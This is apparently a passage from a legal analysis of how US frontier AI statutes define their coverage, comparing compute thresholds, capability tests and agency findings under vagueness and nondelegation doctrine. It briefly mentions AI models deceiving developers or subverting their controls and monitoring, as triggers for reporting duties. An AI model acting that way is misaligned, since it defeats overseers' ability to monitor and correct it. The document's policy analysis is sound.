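The coalition objected more specifically to delegation, arguing that the attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law. It also doubted that bodies without technical expertise should redefine the law's scope, and suggested that yearly review by a legislative committee could keep the definition current "without giving away legislative authority". This is the closest thing to a nondelegation argument in the record. The legislature did what the coalition asked, and the final law lets the Department of Technology recommend changes but allows only the legislature to make them.

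The complaint was legally weak, because the July draft would probably have met California's delegation test. The draft limited the attorney general to covering well-resourced developers at the frontier, and required new legislation to reach anyone else. The complaint probably succeeded because legislators wanted industry's support, or at least less opposition, not because they expected a court to strike down the power.

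For the September hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes made to the bill "to address opposition concerns", and all of them helped developers. The legislature raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only two of the thirteen changes, merging the definitions and removing the attorney general's power, directly addressed the complaints about vagueness and delegation.

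Some edits made the law clearer. The July draft applied to all of a large developer's general-purpose models, except those the developer judged to pose no material catastrophic risk, and it had to explain each exclusion. The final law replaced that judgment with a rule that covers only models above 10^26 operations. It also dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" from the definition of catastrophic risk, leaving only a "single incident".

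Other edits narrowed the law but made it harder to apply. The July draft would have required developers to report any model that used deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it. The final law requires a report only if the deception also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers have less to report, but they must now judge whether the deception meets that standard, and they could judge wrongly. The final law kept the phrase "expert-level assistance" unchanged.

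The legislature also removed two provisions of the amended July draft that would have helped defend the law against a vagueness challenge. The first graded penalties by knowledge, so a developer that broke the law unknowingly and created no serious danger would have faced a penalty of at most $10,000 and had 30 days to correct a first violation. The second would have required auditors, starting in 2030, to report any part of a company's safety protocol that was too unclear to check for compliance. The final law protects false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable, but a drafter worried mainly about fair notice would have kept the graded penalties too.

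### The RAISE Act's ban

New York's RAISE Act has defined its coverage by numbers since the legislature passed it in June 2025, when it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The most abstract provision of that version banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment deleted this ban without replacing it with a measurable one, such as a ban on releasing any model that passed a specified test of weapons knowledge, and left release decisions to developers.

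The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Concern about vagueness might explain why the ban was dropped, since a company's right to sell its product would have depended on the meaning of "unreasonable risk", but it can't explain the lower fines. A wish to match California explains both, because SB 53 has no such ban and caps its penalties at $1 million. Governor Hochul presented the final law as building on California's framework.

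The table compares the early and final versions of the three bills.

| Text | Coverage | Main capability or risk wording | Who could change the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or enough compute for equivalent performance | "Hazardous capability" | The legislature |
| SB 1047, final | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Ban on "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A state agency from 2027, for compute only |
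| SB 53, July 2025 | Developers with a model over 10^26 operations | "Dangerous capability" | The attorney general from 2027 |
| SB 53, final | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | "Catastrophic risk" | The legislature |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Ban on "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | The legislature |
| RAISE Act, final | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | "Catastrophic risk" | The legislature |

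### Two federal devices

Caution about delegation is clearest in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

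A joint resolution goes through both houses and to the President, like any other bill, so an approved definition would have the force of a statute. No developer could argue that Congress had given away its power, or that the Secretary had misread the law by adopting the definition. The Secretary could propose a capability threshold for Congress to enact, though the threshold would still need clear wording.

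Under a 2024 Senate bill, officials would instead have sent Congress recommendations based on what models can do, and Congress would have decided whether to act on them. SB 53 now works much the same way at the state level.

Neither device is legally necessary, since current law would very probably let Congress tell an agency to set the threshold. The sponsors may have been preparing for a stricter Supreme Court, or they may have wanted Congress to stay in charge. The drawback is delay, because Congress has yet to pass its first statute on frontier AI safety and could easily take years to approve a new definition.

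### The reasons drafters gave

Drafters mostly explain their use of numbers in terms of timing, verification and precedent. The July draft of SB 53 is unusually explicit about the first two. It required the attorney general, when redefining covered developers, to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the determination was, and whether outsiders could verify it.

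Timing explains why drafters preferred compute to a named test. Suppose a law covered any model that scored above 70% on a specified biology exam. The law would not be vague, but a developer couldn't know whether it was covered until it had trained the model. A legislature that wants companies to prepare before training therefore has a practical reason to use compute, apart from any constitutional concern.

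The same problem arose with SB 1047. CalChamber described a "catch-22" in which developers had to test a model before certifying it as safe, but could not train it until they had certified it. That overstated the rule. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that developers only had to decide whether they could make the safety determination, and could train with safeguards if they could not. The Assembly committee still removed the exemption, partly because of the timing.

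Wiener defended 10^26 on technical grounds. He told the Senate committee that average performance rises predictably with compute, that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and that those models already showed warning signs. He concluded that it was prudent to start testing for dangerous abilities above 10^26. The committee also noted that President Biden's executive order used the same figure. After that, later drafters could copy the figure without defending a new one, and companies could use one calculation for several laws.

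The executive order adopted 10^26 in October 2023, and SB 1047 lost its equivalent-performance clause by June 5, 2024. The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* on June 28, 2024, so that ruling can't have caused either choice. In 2023, Biden's lawyers could still expect courts to defer to the Department of Commerce's interpretation of a loose capability definition. The vagueness rulings are older and could have had some influence, but the executive order kept its capability definition alongside the number.

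### The capability wording of 2026

The newest federal texts still use capability wording, which suggests that legal limits are not steadily pushing drafters toward numbers. The AI Incident Reporting Act and Executive Order 14409 both provide for capability thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act combines its compute threshold with an emergency power that depends on "imminent catastrophic risk".

*Loper Bright* may have encouraged drafters to delegate definitions expressly, and an express delegation need not contain a number.

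These texts are partly consistent with the legal explanation, since drafters may be more willing to use loose capability wording when less depends on it. The executive order's threshold imposes no duty, and the incident bill requires only reports. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is an exception, though it works through specific orders. Neither bill has passed, and sponsors risk little by introducing loosely worded bills. Every frontier AI law that a US legislature has enacted uses compute to determine what it covers.

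Legal concerns probably helped to remove SB 1047's equivalent-performance clause, and they gave industry a respectable argument against the attorney general's power in SB 53. Timing, the convenience of an existing figure and pressure to reduce the burden on developers better explain most of the other changes.

### Limits that had to keep rising

Export controls on supercomputers show how a clear number can fail. In the 1990s the United States required licenses to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit was 7,000 in 1996. The government raised it to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years.

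Exporters could always tell what the limit was, but its practical significance kept changing. Ordinary chips improved so quickly that a fixed limit would soon have covered common business computers. Buyers could also link several slower computers to match a faster one. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the performance measure with a new one.

SB 1047's rule on fine-tuning would have had a related weakness. A developer that further trained a covered model would have become responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted the figure made sense. OpenAI had said that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65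 million times as many. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous without coming near the threshold.

### Frontier models below 10^26

The 10^26 compute threshold for AI is becoming too high as training methods improve, unlike the old supercomputer limits, which became too low as chips improved.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Other developers may use more compute, but Anthropic's experience shows that a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall below the threshold legislators set to identify such models.

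Legislators had expected compute to keep growing. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023. That would mean about 10^27 operations, starting from the 10^25 that Wiener gave for the largest early models. But the committee already had doubts about relying on compute. Its amendments to SB 53 deleted a finding in the July draft that 10^26 "captures the current frontier of foundation model development".

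Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, which weakens the argument that compute is easy to verify. A developer can count its own operations, but a state attorney general would need the company's records to know whether the law applied.

Under SB 53, a model trained with no more than 10^26 operations can be exempt from most duties, however capable it is, even if the law covers its developer. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its models above that threshold, and only those models need a detailed report at release. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations deceived its developer in a dangerous way, the law would encourage a report but not require one.

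Whether the law covers a model could depend on how the developer counts training compute. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the original training run. A company that builds several releases on one base model might therefore cross 10^26 operations on the third release, even if each round of training was well below that. Kaplan's figures would have to be counted the same way before anyone could say which Claude models the law covers.

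SB 1047's abandoned performance test would have handled these models better. It would have been hard to apply to a middling model near the threshold, but a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 would clearly have qualified on any sensible benchmark. The numerical threshold that survived is clear for every model but misclassifies some of the most capable.

California will soon have a chance to reconsider. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that they might include criteria based on capabilities.

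The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials less discretion, because the Under Secretary could only raise the compute threshold. Suppose that reaching a certain dangerous ability took 10^26 operations in 2024 and that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. The same ability would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by 2026 and about 1.2 × 10^24 by 2028. To keep covering models with that ability, the Under Secretary would have to lower the threshold roughly ninefold every two years. Leaving it unchanged would let more of these models fall below it each year, and raising it would exclude still more. The bill's higher tiers would not help, since a developer's revenue and spending matter only if it has first crossed the compute threshold.

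Congress could change "increase" to "adjust" in the bill, which would let the official lower the threshold as well as raise it. Lowering it would bring in new companies, and some of them would sue. But the court would probably uphold the power under current law, since the bill already tells the official to separate models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not.

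## How one capability rule fares in five different wordings

Suppose Congress wants developers to secure any AI model that can substantially help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Each version below identifies those models differently. In all of them, "secure" means taking the measures listed in the statute, such as protecting the model's weights from theft and checking who has access. The Secretary of Commerce enforces the duty, and a violation carries a civil fine of up to $1 million.

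1. Bare capability wording: "A developer shall secure any model that can substantially help a non-expert make a biological weapon."
2. Knowledge and an advance ruling: "A developer shall secure any model that it knows can substantially help a non-expert make a biological weapon. On request, the Secretary shall rule within 60 days on whether a model qualifies. No developer shall pay a penalty for relying on a ruling that its model does not."
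3. Compute threshold: "A developer shall secure any model trained with more than 10^26 operations."
4. Named test: "A developer shall secure any model that scores at least 60% on version 2 of the Pathogen Laboratory Test" (an invented test).
5. Agency finding: "The developer of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations shall give the Secretary its biological test results. The Secretary may order the developer to secure the model on finding that it can substantially help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The Secretary shall consider its performance with tools, trials with human participants, the help available elsewhere, and how easily users can remove its safeguards. The Secretary shall define 'substantially help' and 'non-expert' by rule."

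The table gives the likely result for each version under current law.

| Wording | Vagueness | Nondelegation | Courts' own reading since *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare capability wording | Survives as a whole, but a fine in a close case could fall | Passes: Commerce gets no power to make rules | The court defines the terms, and Commerce can only try to persuade it |
| Knowledge and an advance ruling | Probably survives even in close cases | Passes: Commerce only applies the statute | A ruling that clears a model protects its developer; one that covers a model is open to full challenge |
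| Compute threshold | Survives, apart from disputes over counting | Passes: Congress set the number | The court decides what counts as training |
| Named test | Survives, but a fine could fall if the law omits the test conditions | Passes for a fixed version, with more risk for automatic updates | The court decides any condition the law leaves out |
| Agency finding | Survives: an order comes before any fine | Passes today, but might fail under Justice Gorsuch's stricter test | Commerce's definitions and findings stand if they are reasonable |

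### What a knowledge requirement adds

A developer fined under the bare wording would argue that it had no notice of where "substantially" begins or whether a "non-expert" is a high school graduate or a chemist who has never grown a virus. Commerce would reply that this is a civil rule for businesses and that the developer had its own test results. Those points should defeat a challenge to the whole statute, but they might not be enough to uphold a fine in a close case if Commerce had published nothing about how to test.

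The bare wording is loose, but it passes the nondelegation test because it gives Commerce no power to make rules. The developer could argue that Congress left the real choice to whoever enforces the law, and Gorsuch has written that vague laws hand lawmaking to prosecutors and judges. Without a grant of rulemaking power, though, courts treat that argument as a vagueness complaint.

If Commerce issued a rule defining "non-expert" anyway, a court would decide the meaning for itself. A court's response to a rule defining "substantially" is harder to predict. Professor Stephenson argues that, with some exceptions, courts should treat an imprecise word as an implicit delegation and uphold any reasonable definition the agency adopts. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* replies that a delegation needs an express basis in the text.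 Commerce would be unwise to rely on Stephenson's view until more courts have adopted it.

As in the drug cases, the knowledge requirement protects a developer who makes an honest mistake. A developer could still raise the Ninth Circuit's objection from the children's data case, that a knowledge requirement does not help when the law leaves its key word unexplained. Letting developers ask for an advance ruling answers most of that objection.

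Under this draft, a Commerce ruling that the law doesn't cover a model has more legal force than a ruling that it does. If Commerce clears the model, the statute bars a penalty, even if a court would have read "substantially" differently. A ruling that the law covers the model is only the agency's opinion, and the developer can ask a court to reject it.

The clause should also tie each ruling to a specific model version and set of tools. If users later discover an ability that the tests missed, the developer could have 30 days to secure the model before the protection ends. As Pulungan's case suggests, Commerce should publish its rulings with trade secrets removed.

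The main weakness of this version is that a developer can avoid the duty by not testing its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that any law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing them. A knowledge requirement strengthens those incentives, because a company that runs no biological tests never learns the fact that would trigger the duty. Congress could require a minimum set of tests and treat a developer as knowing whatever those tests would have shown.

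### A clear number for the wrong models

The compute threshold almost eliminates the vagueness problem, but developers can still disagree about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in training that failed and had to be repeated. If a model keeps learning after release, its total might never stop rising. Unless Congress authorizes Commerce to settle these questions by rule, a court would decide what "trained" means.

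These disputes affect only developers near the threshold. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) notes that training runs usually differ so much in size that a company can tell whether it is above the threshold.

The larger problem is that the number is only weakly related to a model's ability in biology. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites a projection from the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them may be no better at biology than unregulated models. A developer can also distill a large model into a small one that uses a fraction of the compute but may keep much of the dangerous ability.

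The European Union's AI Act offers a partial fix. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A US law could use a similar presumption for biological ability. Disputes about capability would return, but only for developers that chose to challenge the presumption, and everyone else could rely on the number. The rule would still miss dangerous models below the threshold.

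### Which version of the test, and with which tools

The named test gives less notice than it appears to, because a model's score can depend on how the model is run. With a pass mark of 60%, the law would cover the earlier hypothetical model when it had search and code tools (71%) but not under plain prompting (38%).

Congress therefore has to specify a test, a score and the testing conditions: which tools the model gets, how many attempts count, whether the safeguards are on, how much effort the tester must put into prompting and who runs the test. Or it can expressly tell Commerce to set those conditions. If it does neither, a court has to choose them, and the developer has a respectable vagueness defense until the court does.

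The version of the test also matters. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that an agency that adopts an outside standard in a regulation must identify a specific version, and the regulation can't update itself when the standard changes. Congress can include future versions, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. Automatic updates raise a question of private delegation that a fixed version avoids, but a fixed version becomes outdated.

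A fixed test can also lose its value because developers know what is on it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer could lower the score to 55% by removing a few topics from the training data, while leaving most of the dangerous ability in place.

Even an honest score of 45% would not show that a model was safe. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier biology benchmark studies tested a model's knowledge with single queries. Someone trying to make a weapon could work with the model for weeks, describing each failure and trying the correction it suggests. A model that misses many factual questions might still help with that, especially if it can look up the facts it lacks.

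A high score can also mislead, because a model that scored 80% might give a beginner little practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that benchmarks leave out the hands-on skills that laboratory work requires. They also don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model that can give it.

Trials with people measure something closer to what Congress cares about. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure common in biological research. Some had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while others had only the internet. The study distinguishes "real uplift" (a beginner becoming able to do the work competently) from an increase in knowledge.

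But trials are not ready to serve as a legal test. Hands-on studies have been rare, and most have been very small or short. The AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, and graders checked the written plans for 14 elements. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, so the company could conclude only that neither model gave novices material help. If a law depended on the result of such a trial, one unusual participant could determine whether the law applied. Reflection treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several, and an agency could do the same.

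### From the meaning of words to the quality of evidence

Under the agency-finding version, no developer can owe a fine for failing to secure a model until it has received an order naming that model. This removes most of the notice problem but not the risk of uneven enforcement, which Commerce could reduce by publishing its methods and explaining any difference in treatment.

This version is the most exposed to a nondelegation challenge. A developer would argue that the Secretary decides how much help is "substantial", and so decides which companies must comply. Commerce would answer that Congress chose the harm, the kind of user and the factors to consider, which is at least as much guidance as the drug law in *Touby* gave. Commerce would very probably win today. Under Gorsuch's test, the rule's weak point would be the Secretary's power to define "substantially help". Congress could strengthen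 the rule by choosing the comparison itself, for example by covering a model that at least doubles the share of untrained people who complete a specified set of laboratory tasks.

The draft's last sentence matters most under *Loper Bright* because it expressly delegates the two definitions to the Secretary. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) describes the review of delegated discretion as a review for "reasoned decisionmaking". Under that review, the developer's most promising argument is that Commerce's evidence doesn't support its finding.

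To withstand that argument, Commerce would need a record that includes:

- the version of the model it tested, with the prompts, tools, number of attempts and safeguard settings;
- a comparison with what novices can do using the internet or models already on the market;
- its reasoning on each listed factor, including those that favor the developer;
- a response to the developer's own tests and experts;
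- an explanation of how its test tasks relate to making a weapon, since no one can ethically test the real thing.

Suppose Commerce recruits 60 people without laboratory training and asks them to carry out a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Nine of the 30 who use the model finish, compared with three of the 30 who have only the internet. That is three times as many, but if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten.

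The developer would call that result inconclusive. Commerce would not need to prove its finding with scientific certainty, as the *Benzene* plurality said. It would need to acknowledge the uncertainty and show what else supported the finding. Transcripts in which the model identified a mistake that had caused the internet-only group to fail would be valuable. The paper on the laboratory pilot likewise recommends that future studies focus on how uplift happens rather than mainly on statistical significance.

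Secret evidence would weaken the record. The cyber benchmark under President Trump's June 2026 order is classified, and a developer can't contest a test it has never seen. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends giving developers a written explanation with only narrow national security redactions. It notes that the government has long published export control thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Commerce could similarly publish its definition of "substantially help" and the kinds of task it uses, but keep the questions confidential.

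The law should also assign the burden of proof. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the Act lets a developer seek a hearing on an emergency order, where the Secretary has the burden of justifying it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tighter limit on emergency powers. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court should require "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. An order to secure a model is less drastic than an order to withdraw one, so Commerce could usually give notice and wait for the developer's response before acting.

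### Clauses that make any version safer

An express delegation, such as a single sentence telling the Secretary to define a term, protects a rule better against a *Loper Bright* challenge than a page of technical detail. Dudley (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that statutes need not be detailed and precise if they delegate authority unambiguously. The wording can be short. The federal pesticide law, for example, defines "pest" to include any organism "the Administrator declares to be a pest". Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) complains that no chamber, committee or drafting office had taken up the Court's invitation to delegate clearly. That is a fair criticism of Congress as an institution, though sponsors of individual AI bills have started to write clear delegations.

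A broad delegation can solve the *Loper Bright* problem but create a nondelegation one. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause, which states what the law is for and limits future updates. For this duty, it might allow the Secretary to cover only models that materially increase the risk of a biological attack. Such a clause gives the Secretary a principle to follow and a court something to enforce.

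A default value gives developers a standard to follow while an agency writes its rule. Van Arsdale and Frazier report agency estimates of rulemaking time ranging from six months to more than four years, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have kept its original compute figures in force after January 1, 2027 until a state agency adopted new ones. In the agency-finding version, Congress could set a default definition of "non-expert", such as a person with no university training in biology. The danger is that the agency never replaces the default, as happened with the 10^26 figure in President Biden's executive order.

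*Review deadlines.* ARI would make the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as it becomes a worse proxy. The Great American AI Act draft would have required only yearly recommendations on the definitions, starting by January 1, 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer or an advocacy group can sue an agency that misses a deadline for a decision, but a recommendation can be ignored. A deadline doesn't guarantee a good decision, however, and a rushed rule is easier to overturn.

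*Guidance and cure periods.* Commerce can publish guidance on test conditions much faster than it can write a rule. Guidance doesn't bind a court, but once it is published, a developer can't easily claim that nobody told it how to test. A cure period lets a developer fix a first violation before any penalty applies, which protects developers that misread an unclear term in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section allows time to cure unless the danger is too imminent. Under a security duty, a developer could add a missing access control within 30 days, but a cure period can't help once someone has copied the weights.

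When a court strikes down one clause of a statute, it asks whether the rest can work without it and whether Congress would have wanted the rest to survive. A severability clause is evidence that Congress would have. Drafters can also write a fallback, such as a provision that applies the duty to every model above 10^26 operations if a court invalidates the Secretary's power to make findings. Some developers would then have a reason not to sue, because winning would leave them with a broader duty. Commerce should also design its own rules in separable parts, so that losing one part in court doesn't mean losing the whole rule, a risk the Department of Energy ran with its motor rule.

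### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by applying a frontier AI law to large developers, whatever their models can do. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in their procedures can make a safe product dangerous. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because drugs change slowly.

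This approach has advantages. The list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than the list of dangerous models. A company can't escape the law by declining to test, and the law can cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a careless system for vetting employees. Developers would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

The sample clause is partly qualitative because it counts only spending on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", among other things. A company that spends $20 billion a year can ignore the uncertainty in that phrase, but one that spends $1.1 billion could argue about which projects count. A company could also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one,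 and that such evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, want to measure size by revenue because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. They write for a16z, a venture capital firm with an interest in keeping startups exempt, but they make a good point about the cost of an individual model. They estimate that the final training run for one small DeepSeek model probably cost under $1,000, while the research behind it at DeepSeek and Meta cost closer to $1 billion. Measuring a company's total spending or revenue avoids dividing such costs among models. But revenue mainly shows who can afford to comply, and a developer can build a dangerous model before selling anything.

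Arnold and Bernardo prefer thresholds that combine compute with other measures to thresholds based on the developer. They recommend using compute as a first filter and then evaluating capabilities, which track risk more closely than compute does. ARI would start with developers that have trained a model using 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and would have the regulator adopt a capability-based definition once one is workable. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and update such a definition. Of the five wordings, these proposals most resemble the agency-finding version.

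*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. This definition would stay current without amendment, but it would be awkward as a legal trigger because a developer's duties could change whenever a rival released a better model.

The most serious objection to a company-based trigger for the biological weapons duty is that it covers too few developers. A small firm could train a specialized biology model, or modify a model that someone else released, for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make such weapons, and they say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those models. The trigger also wouldn't remove the capability wording from this duty. A developer that spends $5 billion a year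 would know the law applied to it, but unless Congress required it to secure all its models, it would still have to work out which ones could substantially help a non-expert.
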